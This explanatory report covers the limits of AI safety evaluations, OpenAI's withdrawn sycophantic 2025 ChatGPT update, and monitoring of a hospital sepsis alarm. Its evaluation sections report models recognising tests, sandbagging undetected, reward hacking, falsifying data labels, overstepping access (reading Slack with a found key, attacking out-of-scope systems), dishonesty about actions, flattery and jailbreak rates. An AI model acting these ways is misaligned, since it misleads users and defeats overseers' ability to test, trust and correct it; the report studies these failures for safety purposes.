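# AI safety decisions beyond evaluations: monitoring, incident response, human oversight, transparency and whistleblowing

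## What a safety evaluation can and cannot show

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or tends to do, under conditions that the tester chooses. Developers run most of these tests before they release a system. Companies and governments use the results to help decide whether a system is safe to train, release or keep running. Interest in these tests has grown with general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code and increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

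Nobody has a complete list of the uses of a general-purpose model, so its testers have to guess which situations matter. Crash testers, by contrast, know how a car is used and can imitate the worst conditions it will face. Because the guesses about a model can miss important situations, developers and regulators also use evidence from outside the test, such as monitoring of the system in use, incident records and warnings from employees.

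### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures the most that a model can do. Testers might ask it expert questions about viruses or set it a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. An evaluation of behavioural tendency, or propensity, examines what the model does when it has several options, such as whether it stops after a permission check blocks a command or admits that its search tool was broken. A safeguard test examines the protection around the model. Testers try to get past trained refusals and the separate programs that screen requests and answers, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a refusal.

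Anthropic, the developer of Claude, separates these kinds of test in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) The reason is clearest when one model has two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two releases. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying model's knowledge of biology applies to both releases, but a malicious stranger could get more help from one than the other.

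A test result also depends on which protections were switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that help protect the released product, so those scores cover only one layer of defence. Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems, tested a version with safeguards in place, using 1,810 prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while working). The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of attempts matters because an attacker who fails once can usually try again.

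### From a test result to a release

A test score has no effect until someone decides what should follow from it. Developers of the most capable models have converged on a similar sequence of steps for this. They start with threat modelling, in which staff map how a harm might come about: who would attempt it, what steps they would need, and which of those steps a model could make easier. They then write down a threshold, the level of capability at which the threat becomes serious, and the protections they will require if a model reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, calls these promises if-then commitments. The developer then tests the model. If the model crosses the threshold, or if the tests cannot rule out that it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests those.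 Finally, someone with authority judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and approves, restricts or delays the release. Some developers' frameworks provide for a safety case at this point, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

GPT-6 Astra went through this sequence in 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra's result triggered stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, monitoring of all its tool use and a compulsory round of behavioural tests before staff could use it. It did not forbid a release,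 and OpenAI began one on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which followed in November, has the same structure, with capability tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, followed by sections on safeguards and threat modelling.

Sometimes a developer concludes that a model remains below a capability threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at the company's CB-1 level, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and below CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. The company therefore released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable.

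People disagree about how much judgement goes into the last steps. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the model belongs below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have put it above. He thinks Anthropic decided wrongly on a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research. He cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was making research inside Anthropic go roughly 1.9 times as fast, although that figure concerned another internal model. The company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold, interprets the scores and approves the release. The International AI Safety Report supports Mowshowitz's complaint, finding no established mechanism for checking a developer's acceptance of risk before release.

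### Rare failures and unrepresentative trials

Suppose that all of those people act in good faith and that a test of 10,000 trials turns up no failures. How safe is the system? Assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance of a clean result is then

(1 − *p*)^10,000.

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would occur 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3.

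At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 comes to 30,000 failures daily. That is an upper limit, and the test cannot show whether the true number is close to it or zero. If the real rate were 1 in 100,000, the system would fail 1,000 times a day, yet a 10,000-trial test would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, which equals three days of public use. How much 30,000 failures matter depends on their type, since a service can survive that many clumsy answers but not that many working instructions for a nerve agent.

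Whether testers see a rare behaviour depends on how many runs they do. Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deception in AI models, put Astra into a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had tested Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In a further 20,000 runs, with prompts that explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, this gives an upper limit of 1.5 in 10,000 on the rate of falsification in that one situation.

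This arithmetic describes the best case, because it assumes that the trials are representative of real use, and they rarely are. A thousand rewordings of one scenario are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Malicious users also search for inputs that make the model fail, and then share them. Skilled attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to defeat some refusals.

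Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They trace it to three causes. First, many benchmarks (standard question sets) do not measure the skill they are meant to measure, because a model can often reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, a model can score well on benchmarks and still behave badly in use. Third, no team can think of every way a system might fail.

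Safety tests can miss harmful behaviour. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Similarly, in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had passed its tests. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that testers also tend to assume a typical adult user. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may look like ordinary conversation to a child. The paper relies on documented incidents rather than measurements, but it identifies children as a group that adult engineers could easily overlook.

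Testers can make evaluations more realistic by building them from real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce the next turn of each while another model simulated the tool responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Sol received 73 flags. In one of the 34 cases, which nobody had thought to write a test for, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The simulation was imperfect. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks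 are a poor guide to what the public will do.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave more carefully during a safety test than in ordinary use, because its behaviour depends on its input, which can contain signs of a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Their examples come from OpenAI's o3 model, whose chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers) contained remarks that a task might be a test.

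Some developers have been unable to rely on a test's results because the model appeared to recognise the test. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a suite of extreme scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The suite consisted entirely of variants of three scenarios, and the model had shown many clear signs of recognising all three, so Anthropic did not trust the suite to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

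The 2026 system cards contain higher figures. Apollo found explicit remarks about being under evaluation in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment (the match between its behaviour and its developers' intentions). Counts of explicit remarks cover only what a model writes down. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers who examined the model's internal activity found traces of the idea that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts.

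None of this proves that models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the most direct experiment found a limited effect. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misaligned behaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions, and other measures hardly changed. The model may behave somewhat worse when nothing suggests a test. Or it may spot misuse partly by suspecting a set-up, in which case the experiment removed an ability that would also have worked in real use.

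The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's best-known result for Astra. After its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of the answer as a decoy in a neighbouring system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the situation is contrived and that in at least half of the runs Astra's reasoning dealt with how it would be graded. OpenAI replies in effect that this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from spotting the decoy. It has also revised the card to stress that a zero in this test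 does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

A result from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes the zero less reassuring. The institute also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the rate fell about thirtyfold, to 2 in 500. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, so perhaps it would have left real targets alone. But a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test is still dangerous if that belief can be wrong. UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real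 environment as simulated and then attacked.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, distorts capability tests in the same way. In some experiments, models have scored lower than usual after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so without being detected by a monitor built to catch sandbagging. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag undetected, but it leaves open whether the model ever does so unasked. Still, the ability alone weakens the conclusion of a test meant to show that a model *cannot* do something.

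Scores can also be too high. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get marks without doing the task. Gray Swan compared models on this in late 2026, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparison used only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Evaluators would need to check carefully how Gemini 3.8 Flash got its marks before relying on its capability scores.

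### Changes after the test

An evaluation describes a system as it was when it was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this has been tolerable so far. Developers freeze a model before they test it, and the frozen model does not learn from its conversations with users, so the result holds until the next update. If models start to learn continuously in use, the model people are using will soon differ from the one that was tested. In the essay's example, users often push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, most of them for honest reasons, and the assistant gradually learns to give way. According to the essay, continuous learning at scale is still some way off for the leading models.

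However, a model can stay the same while everything around it changes. Bengio and colleagues stress that risk depends on what a system can reach and what it has permission to do, neither of which is a property of the model. A chatbot that gives bad advice about deleting files poses a different hazard once it can delete them. OpenAI documented such a change for Astra. It published the model's card on 3 September and by 29 September had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A business that connects Astra to its own payment system may never document that change.

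METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a test just before release comes too late to prevent some harms. A thief can steal a model's files as soon as they exist, employees can misuse the model inside the company, and an agent with faulty goals can do damage during training or internal use. METR's remedies include testing earlier, forecasting the next model's capabilities, monitoring internal use and protecting whistleblowers. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, but certainly not sufficient.

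### The case for testing, and five other instruments

Evaluations can find a danger before anyone is exposed to it. The November update by Bengio and colleagues reports that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. Without those tests, the evidence to prompt that step could have come only from an attempted attack. Similarly, the UK AISI was able to watch Astra invent false identities and write malicious code for an open-source project without harming any real project.

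A failure in a test shows that the system can fail in that way, while a clean result shows only that these trials did not produce a failure. The release decision should reflect this difference. Tests are also good for comparison. Because Astra and Sol faced the same 54,218 tasks, the drop from 73 serious flags to 34 is some evidence of how the two models differ, even if neither number predicts what the public will see. Testers can also repeat a trial, or change one sentence and run it again, which is impossible with an accident.

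Developers, regulators and employees have five other instruments for dealing with what tests miss. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence about a system's behaviour, use and effects once people are using it. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside its authorised limits; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. Incident response means detecting, containing, reporting and correcting such events, and learning from them. Human oversight covers the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop a system. Transparency duties require a developer to disclose its tests, risks and safeguards. A whistleblower is a worker who reports danger or wrongdoing to a manager, an authority or the public, and legal protection is meant to reduce the personal risk of reporting.

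| Instrument | What it covers | When | Who acts on it | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-deployment monitoring | Behaviour, misuse and effects in real use | Throughout use, including use inside the company | Safety staff at the developer, or at the organisation using the system | Nobody looks, or false alarms swamp the people who do |
| Incident response | A particular harm, near miss or breach of limits | From the first warning until the repair | A response team with power to stop the system; sometimes a regulator | The warning never reaches anyone with authority |
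| Human oversight | A single output or action | Usually before it takes effect | The person using or supervising the system | Automation bias: the person accepts the output without enough checking |
| Transparency | The developer's tests, safeguards and decisions | At release, and after major changes or incidents | Regulators, researchers, customers and the public | The developer leaves out what matters, and outsiders cannot check |
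| Protected reporting by employees | What insiders know and outsiders cannot see | At any time, including before release | Managers, authorities, courts or journalists | Workers fear reprisal, or the recipient does nothing |

Monitoring is the closest complement to testing because it observes real use, which testers can only guess at, but it is patchy. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they ran, and only 9% of small firms did. Among AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 9% had a plan for surveillance after release. A hospital can therefore be using a tool that passed every test its maker ran, with nobody assigned to check whether it works on the hospital's own patients.

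## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn in 2025

OpenAI had staff watching when it released a faulty update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it had withdrawn the update by the following Tuesday. The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most users of ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI regards this behaviour as a safety concern because many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

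OpenAI published two post-mortems. The software developer Simon Willison found the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but compared the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good report on a service outage. Both come from the company at fault. They can be checked against a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

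### How the update learned to flatter

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them, and the training process makes highly rated responses more likely. Each rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behavior then depends on how much weight each signal gets.

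The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank answer. If the thumbs signal gets 40% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the main signal hasn't changed. OpenAI believes something similar happened, and that its changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

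The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation: the teams that analyzed the update found that it gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. If OpenAI's version is right, only checks of the finished model, with all the changes combined, could have revealed the fault.

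### Four checks before launch

Engineers at OpenAI made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The company ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, in which a model answers prepared prompts without contact with the public. The version it eventually released generally did well.

OpenAI could block a launch over a bad result in its safety evaluations, but those tests dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to cause harm, along with questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop releases. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not made that work part of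 its release process.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users to see how the results differ. The company compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

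In the remaining check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced model designers spent time talking to the new version. Some of them said it felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the testers had more or less identified the fault before release.

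OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and later described this as the wrong call. The decision was harder than it now looks. A tester's unease is hard to measure or explain, and OpenAI's posts give no figure for how often its testers had disliked updates that turned out fine. If they objected to every second update, giving them a veto would block many harmless improvements. But OpenAI could have delayed the full release without cancelling it. It could have kept HH with the small group for another two weeks, or asked the testers to collect examples of what bothered them and then counted how often such replies occurred. A delay would have done little harm, because the update was a routine improvement rather than an urgent repair.

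### Why users' ratings favoured flattery

People press the thumbs-up button just after reading a reply, usually before they can know whether the advice was any good. Someone told that a weak business plan is brilliant may be delighted and rate the reply highly, then lose money the next year, which the rating won't reflect. OpenAI conceded in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead novices, attributes sycophancy in chatbots generally, not just OpenAI's, to training that maximises positive user feedback.

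Flattery also makes users less likely to notice that anything is wrong. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study of 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, published in *Science* in March 2026. In personal dilemmas, the models took the user's side 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they had been right. Some people realise later that they were misled. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of user discussions, one person said ChatGPT's praise had made them sure a project would succeed, but they later quit and felt foolish for having trusted it. About 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy, while only 1.3% reported a loss of trust.

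How often users return each day is no better as a sign that they are doing well. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people as they used ChatGPT for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a rising return rate could mean that more users are in trouble.

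The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both the training and the test. Average ratings can also hide effects on small groups. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B group of 10,000 would contain about seven of them, too few to affect an average rating.

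### Discovery and rollback

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By the weekend users were complaining about the excessive praise, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that the replies quickly became a joke on social media. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the flattery without retraining, and gave the company time to prepare a proper fix.

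On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, starting with free users. It spread the rollback over around 24 hours to keep the service stable. Everyone had the older model by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

OpenAI could switch every user back without any action on their part because it had kept the earlier version and ran ChatGPT on servers it controlled. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record two models released in August 2025 for people to run on their own infrastructure, which it could not have rolled back this way. A rollback also cannot retract advice that people have already acted on. Releasing the update to a few per cent of users at first would have exposed fewer people, but only if OpenAI had been measuring something that could reveal the fault. The A/B test was already a small release, and its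 results were favourable despite the fault.

Going back to an earlier version also brings back its faults. GG, the version OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was itself too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI stayed with GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises. But HH was in general use for less than a week and can hardly account for most of them, so they are a reason to doubt that the rollback ended the problem.

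An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other executives received a run of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's monitoring of real use had much the same gap as its tests. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet checking conversations for psychological distress.

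### The promised changes

OpenAI's most important promise was to let behavioural problems, including those with deception, reliability and personality, block a launch. It committed to acting on approximate measurements or qualitative doubts even when an A/B test looks good. The best public evidence that it has let such problems block a launch came in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would continue with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI has therefore been willing to stop a release over everyday misconduct, but the reports do not show whether it would do so when the numbers are good and experts' unease is the only objection, which was the situation with HH.

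The company also promised to test for sycophancy, and it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of prompts. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B figures matter more because OpenAI was now measuring flattery in the kind of live trial where it had previously scored well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) added new evaluations in October, including for emotional reliance. OpenAI claims that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses by 65–80%.

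Those are the company's own measurements, but outside researchers have found improvement too. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

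Monitoring after release also improved, at least for one kind of fault. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its release notes now cover small changes in tone, such as a March 2026 edit to cut teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". But they list limitations only for some releases, such as a June 2025 voice update, and give none for the 2026 changes to the style of ChatGPT's everyday models. OpenAI also promised an "alpha" stage in which volunteers would try some models early, but the notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026 don't mention one.

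OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please users. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that it was colder, and OpenAI quickly restored the old model for paying customers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes Altman's promise that October of a version with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, citing declining traffic, although The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that officials had privately found its potential for harm hard to contain. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI was still adjusting the free version of ChatGPT to make it less flattering. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's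 attorney general had sued the company, alleging that it had concealed features that made ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people using it, a claim the court has yet to test.

### Would one more evaluation have been enough?

A sceptic could reasonably say that all this amounts to one missing test. OpenAI could have foreseen the problem. A researcher had described the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff were already working on a test, and HH's flattery was so blatant that almost any competent test would have caught it.

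However, someone has to suspect a fault before they can write a test for it, and there may be no existing research on the next fault. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that HH was off without a sycophancy score to guide them. A test can also be too narrow even when its designers know what to look for. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A test of single replies would miss that failure. The subjects a test covers also matter. Anthropic's study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude, quoted by Willison, found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

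A sycophancy test would also have understated the problem if it had compared HH only with GG, which was already too flattering. And OpenAI's managers would still have had to decide whether to act on a poor score. If HH had done slightly worse on sycophancy and much better on daily return, they would have faced nearly the same choice, with a test score rather than the testers' unease as the warning. Detecting sycophancy also does not remove it, and experts told Fortune (2025) that a full remedy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models.

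Expert judgement and measurement would have been more useful together. Engineers could have followed up the testers' complaint by counting flattering replies, and managers could have used that count to decide how seriously to take the complaint.

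## A hospital sepsis alarm checked after release

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors try to treat it quickly, because each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health records company Epic Systems, to identify patients at risk. The software reads each patient's record every 15 minutes, produces a score from 0 to 100, and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

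OpenAI judged its ChatGPT update by ratings that users gave right after reading a reply. A hospital has better evidence for judging a sepsis alarm, because it can compare each alert with what later happened to the patient.

### The 2021 study at Michigan

Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and released the first version in 2018, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was proprietary, which made it hard for outsiders to examine. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Those patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis developed in 7% of the stays.

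The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The study also examined what would happen if alerts went off at a score of 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. Alerts would have gone off in 18% of all stays but in only 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test finds) of 33%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. In most of the sepsis cases with an alert, doctors had already given antibiotics in good time. Only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, had both an alert and late treatment.

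Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals record to charge for care. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which gave that doctor no new information.

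Some results elsewhere differed from Michigan's. Published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Later research described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on Epic's figure or Michigan's.

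### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 rather than on billing codes, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had switched to it. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

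| Health system | AUC | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | Share of patients with alerts who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But even at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, four out of five patients with alerts did not develop sepsis. This is because the base rate was low, meaning that few of the patients examined had sepsis. Of 10,000 MetroHealth encounters in the analysis, about 180 involved sepsis, and the model would flag 108 of those. It would also wrongly flag about 4% of the other 9,820, or 393 encounters.

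The last column is higher because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. A hospital can reduce interruptions by silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, but most of the remaining alerts are false.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had no blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model found about 42% of all cases there.

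The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives. The alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, which is enough time to act, but an early warning helps only if staff believe it and respond. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Building a monitoring programme

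A hospital needs a baseline before it switches on an alarm. It can run the model silently for a few months and record the alerts the model would have produced, the cases it would have found and how quickly staff already treat sepsis. It can also use this period to choose its own alert threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of cases, so staff there would have missed many patients if they had copied Emory's 37.

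Evaluators must next decide what counts as a case of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient must have signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. The four health systems inferred suspicion from orders for a laboratory culture and antibiotics. Their computers could therefore label hundreds of thousands of records in the same way, but they would count a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated as not having sepsis, which would make the alarm's sensitivity look higher than it was. Doctors can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of full records, including those of patients who had no alert.

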